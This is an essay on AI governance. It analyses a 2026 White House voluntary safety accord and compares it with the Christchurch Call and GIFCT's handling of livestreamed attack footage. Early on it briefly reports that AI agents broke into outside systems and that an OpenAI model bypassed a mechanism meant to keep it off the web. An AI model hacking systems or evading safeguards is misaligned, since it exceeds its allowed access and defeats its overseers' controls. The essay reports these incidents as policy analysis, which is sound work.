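### The four commitments

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. Large companies use a similar system to guard against errors in their accounts. Staff follow set procedures, an internal team checks the procedures, an outside auditor examines them, and a board committee receives the results.

**Internal controls.** Each company is to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to cover. The controls must also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this clause, the part of the accord most clearly shaped by the crisis, with the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The companies promise to implement controls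 with this purpose, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the break-ins will stop. After another break-in, a company could argue that it had kept its word because it had robust controls in place, even though they failed.

Guardrails like those in the accord have failed before. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the leading companies already had them, and that the OpenAI model behind one of the summer's break-ins had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The accord's most important omission is therefore a definition of "robust". The Seoul text at least required companies to say publicly how much risk was too much, whereas the accord contains no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model.

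The company must "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended and that someone fixes any problems. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The word "empower" matters because people inside OpenAI had seen a problem but lacked the authority to make others act. However, the accord doesn't specify the team's powers, so a company could meet the requirement with a team that can block a release or, arguably, with one that can only write memos.

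Under the accord, each company is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. This goes further than the 2023 commitments, under which outside experts tested models but nobody examined the company's own procedures, and further than the Seoul text, which let companies decide whether to involve outsiders. But an auditor can find that a company's controls work as designed without considering whether the design is good enough. The company also chooses the auditor, and the accord doesn't specify what qualifications or access the auditor must have, or require anyone to publish the findings.

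An independent committee of the board of directors is to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company deals with any problems they identify. The auditor can then report to someone other than the managers under examination. The protection this offers will vary between companies. Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors there who defied him would risk their seats.

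Deutscher reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices before the signing. OpenAI's board, for example, had set up a safety and security committee in 2024. For such a company, the accord is mostly a promise to keep an existing arrangement.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices as models become more capable, which is the only task they committed to do jointly. The four commitments do not include sharing information about risks and vulnerabilities, which the 2023 signatories had promised at least to work toward.

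### "Morally binding"

News reports differed widely on how binding the text was. webindia123 wrote that it "mandates" the four layers, Deutscher wrote that it "urges" companies to adopt them, and Mascellino used "should". The commitment itself comes near the end, where the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. They add that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The 2023 signatories had expected regulation to replace their promises, but those of 2026 described it only as a possibility, with no date.

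Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and no court or agency hears complaints under it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, an article for a privacy professionals' association, reports that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. Trump said that the authorities would catch people who used the models for harm, and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that acts against companies for deceiving consumers. The agencies Trump named would pursue criminals and foreign adversaries, not a company that simply neglected to hire an auditor.

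President Trump also compared the document to a constitution and stressed that he had "signed it as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. A constitution normally sets up institutions that can enforce it. This one-page text gives the government nothing to do, unlike the Christchurch Call, in which governments made promises of their own. Trump went further than the document when he spoke to reporters about oversight. He suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, Rugaber and colleagues reported.

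Some participants wanted more to follow. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", and Amodei, the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, said that the means of addressing AI's risks were "still under discussion". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the work finished.

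The federal government also had an executive order of June 2026 that dealt with early government access to frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised companies to consider allowing for an access period of up to 30 days before a release, and found some continuity with the testing that companies had promised Biden in 2023. Government experts who examine a model before release could discover dangers that a company had missed, but their examination would not show whether the company's internal team had any power or whether its board read the auditor's report.

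### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord itself contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. The White House published them that evening. As set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to do the following:

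- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- by the same day, "aim" for an independent committee of its board to meet and consider how well the company is complying.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask six companies for their auditor's name and their roadmap. A refusal would be informative, even though the companies have not promised to name the auditor.

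The order of the steps is odd, however, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. At first, the auditors may have little to measure the controls against. Stan points out that the companies also did not agree on when the auditors must finish. A board committee could review compliance in January without having seen an audit and still meet its deadline. The wording on the committee meeting is also weaker than the rest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having standards in place but "will aim" to have the committee meet.

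It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means a shared minimum that the six companies agree on or separate standards that each company sets for itself. A shared minimum would let an auditor compare the companies and identify weak performers. Separate standards would repeat the weakness of the Seoul thresholds, because each company would be measured against its own choices.

The three AI pledges compare with the Christchurch Call as follows.

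| | Christchurch Call | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2019 | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| What prompted it | A livestreamed massacre | Rapid progress in AI and fear of future harm | Fear of severe future harm | Break-ins by AI agents |
| Companies at launch | 8 | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Governments' own promises | 5, plus 13 shared with companies | None | None | None |
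| Central promise by companies | Prevent uploads of terrorist content and remove it at once | Test models before release and report on them | Publish thresholds; don't deploy if risk stays above them | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee |
| Deadlines | None | None | Frameworks by February 2025 | None at signing; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Companies report on themselves | Companies report on themselves | Companies assess themselves and explain any role for outsiders | An internal team, an auditor hired by the company and its own board |
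| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None | None |

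## Four views of the coalition as a model

People who recommend the Christchurch coalition as a model for AI favor different parts of it. Jacinda Ardern recommends the way the Call brought governments, companies and civil society together. Brad Smith of Microsoft praises its emergency arrangements, and GIFCT's directors praise the forum itself. Some critics think the coalition has too much power over what people may post, while others think it is so weak that it may mainly delay legislation. A third objection is that AI failures are the wrong kind of problem for this model, whatever it has achieved against videos.

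### The case for copying it

Ardern left politics in early 2023 and that June published *There's a model for governing AI* in the Washington Post (Ardern, 2023). The month before, leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had each presented a blueprint for governing AI. Ardern described herself as "no AI expert" and left the content of the rules to others. She wrote about how to develop them, a subject on which she had strong views that came "from bitter experience".

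NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI* quotes Ardern's argument that AI is changing too quickly for "any single regulatory fix", that solutions have to work across jurisdictions, and that governments cannot do the job without the companies that build the systems. She concludes that collaboration is "the only option". This follows only if companies will keep their commitments without a law to compel them, and Ardern offers the Christchurch Call as evidence that they will.

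Ardern judged that existing institutions were not equipped for the problem, so she approached President Macron, and they launched the Call within two months of the attack. Leaders now meet every year to set priorities, and French and New Zealand officials run working groups in between. Ardern credits the coalition with new crisis protocols, safeguards on livestreaming and a stronger GIFCT, and she thinks its most useful contribution to AI may be "the model itself". Supporters can take up a new problem without negotiating a new treaty. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reported that they did so with AI in November 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call.

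Ardern has since recalled at an event that New Zealand "very briefly" held slightly more power than the companies, when journalists were asking whether Facebook's executives had been in touch (McNamara, 2026, *Jacinda Ardern calls for stronger social media accountability in preventing online harm*). If such moments are short, a pledge has an advantage over a statute because leaders can finish it before the moment passes. But Ardern doesn't regard the Call as a replacement for regulation. At the same event, she said the law should treat social media companies as publishers, responsible for what they distribute.

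Smith, Microsoft's president, emphasised responding quickly to an attack. At a 2023 event that GZERO Media hosted in partnership with Microsoft, he compared the crisis protocol to a hospital's emergency service. He said people at the companies and in governments are on call like doctors, and when a shooting happens, "everybody immediately is alerted". The comparison assumes that companies lose time in a crisis mainly because they don't know whom to contact or what the others will do. For AI, the equivalent would be a list of people at each developer and in government who could tell one another within minutes that an agent had entered an outside system and how it got in.

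Naureen Chowdhury Fink, GIFCT's executive director, judges such partnerships first by who takes part and then by whether the participants agree on which harms to address. In a 2026 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy, she said that two decades of counterterrorism work had involved companies too little. GIFCT's members still define terrorism slightly differently, but they have agreed on a common set of severe material that they can all hash. Fink considers this an underestimated success, since governments sometimes took decades to agree that they faced a shared threat.

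Both measures concern how a coalition forms, and a coalition could do well on both without preventing any harm. But Fink also describes an effect on the companies themselves. Applicants must meet membership criteria, and GIFCT's staff work with those that fall short for as long as it takes. A small company may therefore have to improve its rules before it shares any hashes. Ardern makes the related argument in GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern on AI's role in countering extremism online* that smaller operators need access to the tools.

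Supporters of the AI pledges have also stressed speed. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, said that companies and governments could create and refine such "soft law" much faster than legislation. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that a voluntary trial shows lawmakers which practices work before making them compulsory. He cites NEPA, which requires environmental reviews of American projects, as a law that backfired. Full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

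Three months before the 2026 accord, Google proposed an institution somewhat like GIFCT. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) suggested that an industry-backed organisation could set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. The federal government would oversee this organisation, whereas governments only advise GIFCT.

### The case that it concentrates power

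Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, gave critics of such coalitions the term "content cartel", which *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) defines as an arrangement between platforms to remove content or users "without adequate oversight". Douek does not reject cooperation, and one of her examples is a good argument for it. Islamic State supporters had begun using JustPaste.it, a content-sharing site that a young man in Poland ran alone. He struggled to moderate material in Arabic, and one option was to remove all of it. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option by helping him find the propaganda.

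Douek is concerned that responsibility becomes harder to trace when companies act together. Suppose a company mistakes a human rights group's video of an air strike for propaganda and adds its hash to the database. Other members then match and remove the video, which would have stayed up on their platforms had the company acted alone. The group doesn't know which company made the mistake, and it must appeal to each platform separately.

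GIFCT answers that a match does not oblige anyone to remove anything. Douek replies that most small companies lack the time and staff to check individual matches, so in effect they accept someone else's decision. Courtney Radsch, then at the Committee to Protect Journalists, gave an example in Just Security's *GIFCT* (2020). At an event in 2019, a small company asked for a list of hashes it could simply plug in, because it had no capacity to moderate content itself.

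Errors of this kind have occurred even where almost everyone agrees on what to remove. In 2008, the Internet Watch Foundation added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to the British list of child abuse images, which it maintains. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could not edit any page on Wikipedia. Douek expects more mistakes with terrorist content because companies have to decide what counts as incitement or glorification. She would let them cooperate, under proper oversight, on footage like the Christchurch video. On "glorification of terrorism", she thinks each company should decide for itself and defend its decision in public. Glorification accounted for about three-quarters of the database's behaviour-labelled hashes at the end of 2025, so if she is right, members are sharing many hashes for content they should judge separately.

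Douek also argues that joint action makes decisions look sounder than they are. When several platforms remove the same material, people may think that each decided independently, although one company decided and the others followed. A joint institution can also reassure the public without uncovering much. Her example is the Global Network Initiative, which technology companies helped found in 2008 after scandals over Yahoo's and Google's conduct in China. It arranged human rights audits of its members, but these failed to reveal how much user data many of them were sharing with the US government. The public learned about the sharing from Edward Snowden's leaks, and EFF, a founding member, resigned from the initiative.

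The rights groups that wrote to GIFCT in 2020 were most worried about government pressure to remove lawful posts, which they called "extralegal censorship". Eighteen groups wrote to the founding companies in February, and sixteen, mostly the same ones, wrote to GIFCT's first director in July. Human Rights Watch (2020) published both letters. A government that cannot get a court to order a lawful post's removal can still persuade a company that the post breaks the company's own rules, which are often broader than the law and apply worldwide. If the company agrees, the post disappears in every country without a judge considering it, and a shared database could extend the removal to other platforms. The groups feared that seats on GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee would give governments more opportunities to apply this pressure.

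Radsch expected governments to go further and effectively require companies to use the database. At the time, the UK was planning to impose a "duty of care" on platforms. A court or regulator could treat a company's failure to use an existing database of terrorist content as a breach of that duty, even if no law mentioned GIFCT. She thought governments might also tell companies what to hash, and described such companies as "voluntold".

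The letter writers also objected that the database implied a global consensus on the meaning of terrorism when none exists, and that companies had applied their definitions mainly to Islamist material. They feared that automatic removal would destroy evidence of war crimes, especially from Syria and Yemen. They asked for an independent assessment of the risks to human rights and an outside audit of the content behind the hashes.

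The groups' response to GIFCT's invitation complicates the claim that the coalition includes critics. They refused to apply for seats on the advisory committee, which they thought would be "window-dressing". Some receive money from governments that might also have seats, and others risk surveillance or reprisals. By their own account, their refusal left the committee almost entirely to officials and academics, although some of the groups joined GIFCT's working groups. Radsch did join the Christchurch Call's advisory network. She writes that at one of its meetings she asked Ardern how much legitimate journalism and human rights documentation it was acceptable to lose in trying to eradicate terrorist content, and that Ardern did not respond.

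### The case that it is too weak

The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against extremist material, has criticised GIFCT for removing too little. In *Content Moderation Shortcomings Are Topic Of Tech-Led Counterterrorism Initiative* (2020), it complains that GIFCT promised effective industry standards in 2017 and had not delivered them. Ardern begins the coalition's story with Christchurch, but the Counter Extremism Project treats the attack as a test that the coalition failed, since GIFCT and its database already existed when users uploaded the video to Facebook 1.5 million times. A year later, the Counter Extremism Project's staff could still find the footage on Google Drive, which is run by a founding member's parent company. The organisation concluded that the time and resources spent on the forum had "amounted to very little".

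The argument assumes that companies will do less than they could unless someone makes them do more. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, said at a 2026 summit that stronger AI safeguards will probably cost more and that companies "might not do the right thing" unless somebody forces them (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI regulation*). *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, argues that a company can violate its own safety framework without serious repercussions, and that the pursuit of profit can wear down its safety practices even if its leaders mean well.

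Bengio still sees some value in pledges. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, he welcomed the Seoul commitments, particularly the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously have to" accompany them. Three months later, Bengio (2024) defended SB 1047, a California bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, partly because its requirements were close to what leading companies had already promised. That similarity makes a company's opposition harder to defend, since the law should add little burden if the company intends to keep its promise and is necessary if it doesn't.

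According to The Logic, he thinks regulators lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, so the law should require developers to have independent auditors or insurers assess their products. The 2026 accord also calls for outside auditors, but makes this voluntary. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. President Trump presented this freedom as a strength, telling reporters he saw "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

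Alex Pascal argues in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* that governments should regulate AI as they do other technologies and resist the idea that it needs an entirely new policy vocabulary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Alex Pascal*, he helped lead AI policy in the Biden White House until June 2023, the month before it announced its voluntary commitments. His argument conflicts with Ardern's starting point. If AI is an ordinary subject for regulation, governments can start with the agencies and laws they already have, and anyone proposing a special coalition has to explain what it would add.

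A weak pledge can do harm if it takes the place of a strong law. A government that has announced an agreement may feel less pressure to legislate, and companies can cite the agreement as proof that they are already acting. Douek traces GIFCT to European Union legislators' threat to legislate unless companies adopted "voluntary" initiatives. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, assessed the 2023 White House commitments in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* and left open whether they would be "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation. Wildeford's argument about voluntary trials gives a reason to expect the former. Either outcome is plausible, depending on what lawmakers do after the signing.

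### Where the critics disagree with each other

Critics of both kinds distrust companies that judge their own performance, but their demands often conflict. The Counter Extremism Project wants platforms to apply consistent standards and faults GIFCT for failing to coordinate them. Douek regards consistency as a danger where people reasonably disagree about what to remove. If GIFCT became faster and stricter, it would address the Counter Extremism Project's complaint but aggravate Douek's, while slower decisions with a human review of every match would have the opposite effect.

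Both sides use the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages and media, as an example. The Counter Extremism Project found the Christchurch video there a year after the attack and counted this as a failure to remove it. Douek reports that a French police unit asked the Archive in 2019 to take down more than 500 addresses as terrorist propaganda. One was a page of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, and another held a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. A system strict enough to satisfy the Counter Extremism Project would have to work much faster and still avoid mistakes like these.

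Bengio wants legislation to make companies keep their promises, while Radsch fears that it will turn a voluntary database into compulsory censorship. These positions can be compatible, since a law could require an outside audit of the coalition without requiring any company to use its list. Douek and Radsch both ask governments to mandate independent checks of this kind.

The conflict may be milder for AI because most of the pledges restrain what companies build, whereas the Christchurch Call restrains what their users post. EPIC, an American privacy and civil liberties group, responded to the 2023 commitments by asking Congress for "meaningful, enforceable guardrails". Concentrated power could still become a problem if AI developers began sharing lists of banned users, or if the six signatories of the 2026 accord wrote standards that only very large companies could afford to meet.

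People can also support both the coalition and binding rules. Ardern now sits on the advisory council of LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded (LawZero, *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*). She and Bengio both value pledges and want companies to have legal duties. They differ mainly in emphasis: Ardern stresses that a coalition can do a lot before laws are passed, while Bengio stresses that it can guarantee little.

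### The objection that AI failures are not copies

The comparison with AI may fail even if GIFCT works well. GIFCT's main tool is a shared hash database, and one company's hash helps the others only because they are all looking for copies of the same file.

A new AI failure gives companies nothing like a hash to search for. An agent that breaks into a computer system may take a different route each time, and another company's model may fail in some other way. Engineers can describe what happened, but someone must then interpret the description and work out whether it applies to a different model. Hashing could not have helped with the original Christchurch livestream either, because it was not a copy of anything.

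The companies' incentives differ as well. A platform that shares a hash of a gunman's video reveals nothing embarrassing, since the gunman made the video and no platform wants it. An AI developer that reports a break-in by its own agent admits a fault in its product. It might also face lawsuits and have to tell competitors how its systems work. A coalition that can cooperate against an outside threat could break down when each member is a possible source of the harm.

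The nearest published argument concerns an earlier extension of the same model. Companies first used shared hashes against child abuse images, then cited that success when they applied the method to terrorist content. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, objected that the two differ because there is a consensus on what child abuse imagery is. Brian Fishman, then Facebook's head of counterterrorism, acknowledged that academics, activists and journalists may have good reasons to share terrorist propaganda, unlike child abuse images. Douek, who quotes them both, describes a pattern in which each proposed extension draws support from the one before, although the new problem is harder to define. Applying the model to AI failures would extend it further, from files whose classification is disputed to events that may involve no shared file.

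Ardern could answer that she never proposed a database of AI failures. She recommends a way to bring people together, and Smith recommends a way to alert them, neither of which requires a hash. GIFCT now activates its Incident Response Framework for some attacks that produce no footage. The objection is therefore strongest against anyone who expects an AI forum to repeat the database's results, and weaker against those who want only the meetings and emergency contacts. But those who want only these have fewer achievements to cite, because the database is the most concrete thing the companies have built together.

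### The questions that divide them

The disagreements come down to six questions, most of which the record can at least partly answer.

1. Did the coalition slow the spread of attack footage? Ardern and Smith need it to have done so. The figure of 1.5 million uploads doesn't settle the matter, since Ardern cites it for copies that Facebook blocked or removed and the Counter Extremism Project cites it as a failure.
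2. Can outsiders check what the coalition does? Douek would accept a good deal of cooperation if independent experts could inspect it and correct its errors.
3. Does its remit keep growing? A tool that stayed with footage of massacres would worry the rights groups much less than one that governments could extend to any speech they disliked.
4. Do companies stay, and keep their promises, when doing so costs them something? Bengio's case depends on their tendency not to, and Fink's on the norms that membership creates.
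5. Do pledges need law behind them? If they do, it also matters whether signing a pledge brings a law closer or delays it.
6. Can incident sharing work for AI as it does for hashes? If it can't, even a complete success against terrorist videos would tell AI companies little about how to learn from one another's failures.

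## Whether the coalition slowed the spread of attack footage

A handful of people usually watch footage of an attack live, then someone saves a copy and posts it elsewhere, where far more people see it. Companies have become faster at stopping live broadcasts. It is much less clear whether copies spread any less than they did in 2019, even though GIFCT's database is designed to detect them.

### Five attacks compared

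The table compares Christchurch with four later attacks for which GIFCT activated its crisis procedure. The delay is the time from the start of the violence to the activation, when members can begin adding hashes of the footage to the database. A dash means the accounts named below give no figure.

| Attack | Live viewers | How the stream ended | Delay before GIFCT's alarm | Distinct items hashed | Copies outside GIFCT's members |
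|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Fewer than 200 | Ran its full 17 minutes | No procedure existed | More than 800 videos | On a file-sharing site before Facebook knew of the video |
| Halle, October 2019 | 5 | Ran for 35 minutes | About 7 hours | 36 videos | Full video on BitChute and 4chan a day later |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 28 at most | Twitch cut it within 2 minutes of the first shots | About 2 hours | 740 images and 130 videos | More than 3 million views on Streamable |
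| Eskişehir, August 2024 | – | – | At least 1 hour 37 minutes | – | – |
| San Diego, May 2026 | At least 3 | – | About 20 hours | 110 images and videos | – |

Very few people watched any of these attacks live. In Halle, Germany, a gunman killed two people near a synagogue and broadcast the attack to five live viewers on Twitch, Amazon's streaming site for video gamers. Twitch took 30 minutes to find and delete the recording, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, and about 2,200 people had seen it by then. Segarra wrote that the broadcast lasted 35 minutes before Twitch pulled it (*Twitch Hosted a Livestream of the German Synagogue Shooting for 35 Minutes*, 2019), but the video was 35 minutes long, so the broadcast probably ended before anyone intervened.

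Cutting off a livestream quickly is not enough to contain the footage. Twitch stopped the Buffalo stream within two minutes of the first shots, which kept the rest of the shooting off the air. But one saved copy was enough to start the second stage, and members went on to find more than three times as many distinct videos as they had after Halle. Millions of people watched one of the copies.

GIFCT's alarm came sooner after Buffalo than after Halle. Leslie Miller of YouTube, who chaired the forum's board, wrote in GIFCT's annual report (2022) that debriefings had been "instrumental in improving response time". She gave no figures, and response times did not steadily improve in later attacks. The stabbing in Eskişehir, Türkiye, is hard to time exactly, but Crisis24's security alert *Turkiye* (2024) had already reported the attacker's arrest at 4:45 p.m. New York time, and GIFCT's *Incident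 Response* (2024) puts the alarm at 6:22 p.m. In San Diego, two teenagers attacked a mosque just before noon on 18 May 2026, PBS News Hour reported, and GIFCT raised its alarm the next morning (GIFCT 2026).

These delays are a poor measure of how fast GIFCT works, because they include the time before any footage surfaces. Halle is the only case where that time can be separated from GIFCT's own response time. According to GIFCT's (2019) timeline, its founding companies were in touch about two hours after the attack began, and eyewitnesses had said that the gunman wore a camera. GIFCT learned of the video more than four hours later, then took 54 minutes to declare an incident. Most of the seven hours therefore passed before GIFCT knew there was a video to hash. This is a weak defence, because Twitch belongs to a member company and, if the Combating Terrorism Center's account is right, had deleted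 the recording hours earlier.

The San Diego footage may simply have been slow to emerge. At least three people watched the attack on video calls, according to Ground News's aggregator page *Several People Watched San Diego Attack Live on Video Calls, Recordings Show* (2026), so there may have been no public stream for a moderator to notice. Discord told CBS News that it had found no evidence the stream originated on its service. Authorities in North Carolina later charged a 17-year-old girl with murder. The district attorney alleges that she recorded the broadcast and circulated the attackers' writings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DA says a teen who recorded San Diego mosque shooting livestream* (2026).

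The number of items hashed is an even weaker measure of how widely people saw the footage. GIFCT called the Halle material "significantly less impactful online" than Christchurch's and cited its count of 36 videos as support, but that count reflects how many versions members found, not how many people watched. The companies had promised measurable public reporting only months before, but they withheld data that might have tested GIFCT's statement, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Social networks withhold data on shooting video*. GIFCT's Buffalo debriefing, *Incident Response* (2022), acknowledges that the number of hashed items does not show views, uploads or reach.

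### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022, a white supremacist killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had carefully planned how to broadcast the shooting. His diary, kept on a private Discord server, shows that he chose Twitch over Facebook partly because people could watch Twitch without an account. He tested a stream there in March. About half an hour before the attack, he invited people to the Discord server, and 15 of them opened it.

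The Buffalo gunman streamed for about 25 minutes, mostly while driving. The audience peaked at 22, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes, *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, later put the total audience at 28 or fewer, based on how many times people had started the video. Twitch declined to explain how it reacted so quickly, saying that an explanation would help others evade it. Megan Squire, a specialist in online extremism, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that a viewer had probably flagged the stream.

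GIFCT's debriefing does not give the time when GIFCT first learned of the attack or the stream, but describes it as a small organisation that had spent the past year testing commercial alert services. Under GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, the database could be opened only if an attacker's video showed murder or attempted murder and was either already on members' platforms or so widespread that its arrival there seemed inevitable. The Operating Board then had to approve activating the protocol. In 2022 only the four founding companies had seats on the board, so Amazon, which owned the site that had carried the stream, had no vote.

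GIFCT activated its incident procedure at 4:52 p.m., about two hours after the shooting. Some delay was built into the procedure because a video that nobody had yet copied would not have met the criteria. GIFCT had rehearsed this kind of activation with its members four days earlier, so lack of practice was not the problem. Over the next 25 hours and 39 minutes, until GIFCT closed the incident, members added hashes for about 870 distinct items.

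Meanwhile, someone had uploaded a copy to Streamable, a small site used mostly for video game clips. Streamable was not a GIFCT member and had no access to the database. When the Washington Post alerted the company early on Sunday, the newspaper received an automatic reply saying that staff worked Monday to Friday. Streamable removed the video that afternoon, after more than 3 million views.

Larger sites supplied much of that audience. One Facebook post linking to the Streamable copy drew more than 500 comments and 46,000 shares, and stayed up for over ten hours. Some users who reported the link were told that it didn't break Facebook's rules. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later said that the link did break the rules, and blocked links to the video. Facebook's software would probably have stopped the same people from uploading the footage itself. But the database held hashes of pictures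 and videos, not of web addresses, so members couldn't use it to recognise a link.

In 2021 GIFCT announced plans to address this gap by adding hashes of web addresses and of attackers' manifestos in PDF form, but neither was ready when the Buffalo attack happened. Both were in place by the end of 2022. The addresses come from Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed organisation that alerts platforms to terrorist material whether or not they belong to GIFCT. By 19 May 2022 it had found 105 distinct copies of the Buffalo video and manifesto on 26 platforms.

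GIFCT's members had not removed all the footage from their sites either. According to HSToday, the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that monitors extremism, found it on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter five days after the attack, as well as on Reddit, Telegram, BitChute and Gab.

### Two official reviews

Ofcom and the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, published their conclusions about the Buffalo attack within a week of each other in October 2022. Ofcom already regulated Twitch, TikTok and BitChute, which were legally based in Britain. James investigated at the request of the state's governor.

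James's office obtained thousands of pages of documents by subpoena from companies including Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, according to Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*. Her report states as fact that a viewer recorded the stream and that the recording then spread on fringe sites, which Ofcom had called likely but unproven. James put much of the blame on 4chan, where the gunman had absorbed racist material, and on a general lack of oversight. ASIS International's *New York Mass Shooter Followed Footsteps of Previous Attackers Online, Investigation Finds* quotes her finding that attackers had "weaponized" livestreaming sites to encourage imitators. Experts who spoke to Michigan Public (2022) cautioned officials against looking only at online spaces.

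The British review, Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), is more directly relevant to the coalition. It draws on more than 20 meetings with companies, researchers and officials, and reaches two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In the summary, Ofcom credits GIFCT, the Christchurch Call and similar initiatives with "a notable impact" in reducing the spread of footage since Christchurch. In the body, it writes that industry responses "appear to have played very little role in determining spread".

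Ofcom based the second statement on a comparison with Memphis, where a man broadcast part of a series of shootings on Facebook Live in September 2022. GIFCT issued the same level of alert as it had for Buffalo. GIFCT (2022) reported that members hashed only about 50 distinct items before the alert ended 18 hours later. The footage spread much less than the Buffalo video. The Memphis gunman apparently had no ideology, while the Buffalo gunman had sympathisers who wanted his video to circulate, and 4chan users discussed how to keep it online.

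The comparison shows that an attacker's following has a large effect, but it doesn't show that the alarm had none. Without the database, the Buffalo video might have spread further still. But the favourable statement in Ofcom's summary is no better supported. It relies on the opinions of people Ofcom interviewed, and those who agreed to be named include GIFCT, the Christchurch Call's own staff in the New Zealand government and Facebook's former head of counterterrorism. Ofcom gives no figures for the reduction, did not use its formal powers to obtain information and made no findings of fact.

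Ofcom decided not to open enforcement investigations into the three platforms it regulated, but it pressed BitChute about the effectiveness of its safety measures. A year later, Ofcom (2023) announced that BitChute had agreed to improve them.

### Why the credit is hard to assign

The best-documented improvement since 2019 is how quickly Twitch cut the Buffalo stream. The hash database cannot have caused this, because it detects copies of known footage and the broadcast was live. The Christchurch Call may have contributed, since Amazon, which owns Twitch, had promised under it to take effective measures on livestreaming. But Twitch had also carried the livestream of the Halle attack, which gave it a strong reason of its own to prevent another.

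Other companies were changing their own products over the same years. After Christchurch, Facebook barred people who broke certain rules from using its live service and made its software detect violations faster. YouTube required at least 50 subscribers to stream from a phone. The Buffalo gunman's diary suggests that such restrictions influenced him. He worried that Facebook's rules would limit his reach, so he used another site. Howell argues that the platforms achieved most of the real gains themselves and would very likely have done so without the Call. She points out that the Call promoted a tool that Google built for smaller platforms. This is also an opinion, because Google supports the Call and nobody can say how hard it would have worked on the problem if it hadn't signed.

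Comparing members with non-members doesn't show whether the coalition slowed the spread of footage. Facebook told Ofcom that people had mostly shared links to the Buffalo video on its services, not the footage itself. In 2019, according to Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting*, roughly 300,000 copies of the Christchurch video got onto the site before Facebook removed them. If Facebook's account is accurate, matching worked far better the second time. Streamable did much worse than Facebook, but it was also a tiny company with no weekend staff, so GIFCT membership was only one of many differences between them.

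Companies' own totals are also easy to misread. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours, and blocked 1.2 million of them at upload. That is 80% of the copies it found. If it missed another 500,000, it blocked only 60% of all copies, and if it missed 1.5 million, 40%. Nobody outside the company can tell which percentage is closest. Even Ofcom misread these figures, treating the 1.2 million as additional to the 1.5 million.

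For a better test, a member could publish how long copies of a video survived on its site before and after it received the hash. The attack, the company and the audience would be the same, so a sharp drop would be good evidence that sharing helped. GIFCT could ask members for these figures after every alarm, but its published summaries give the number of distinct items instead.

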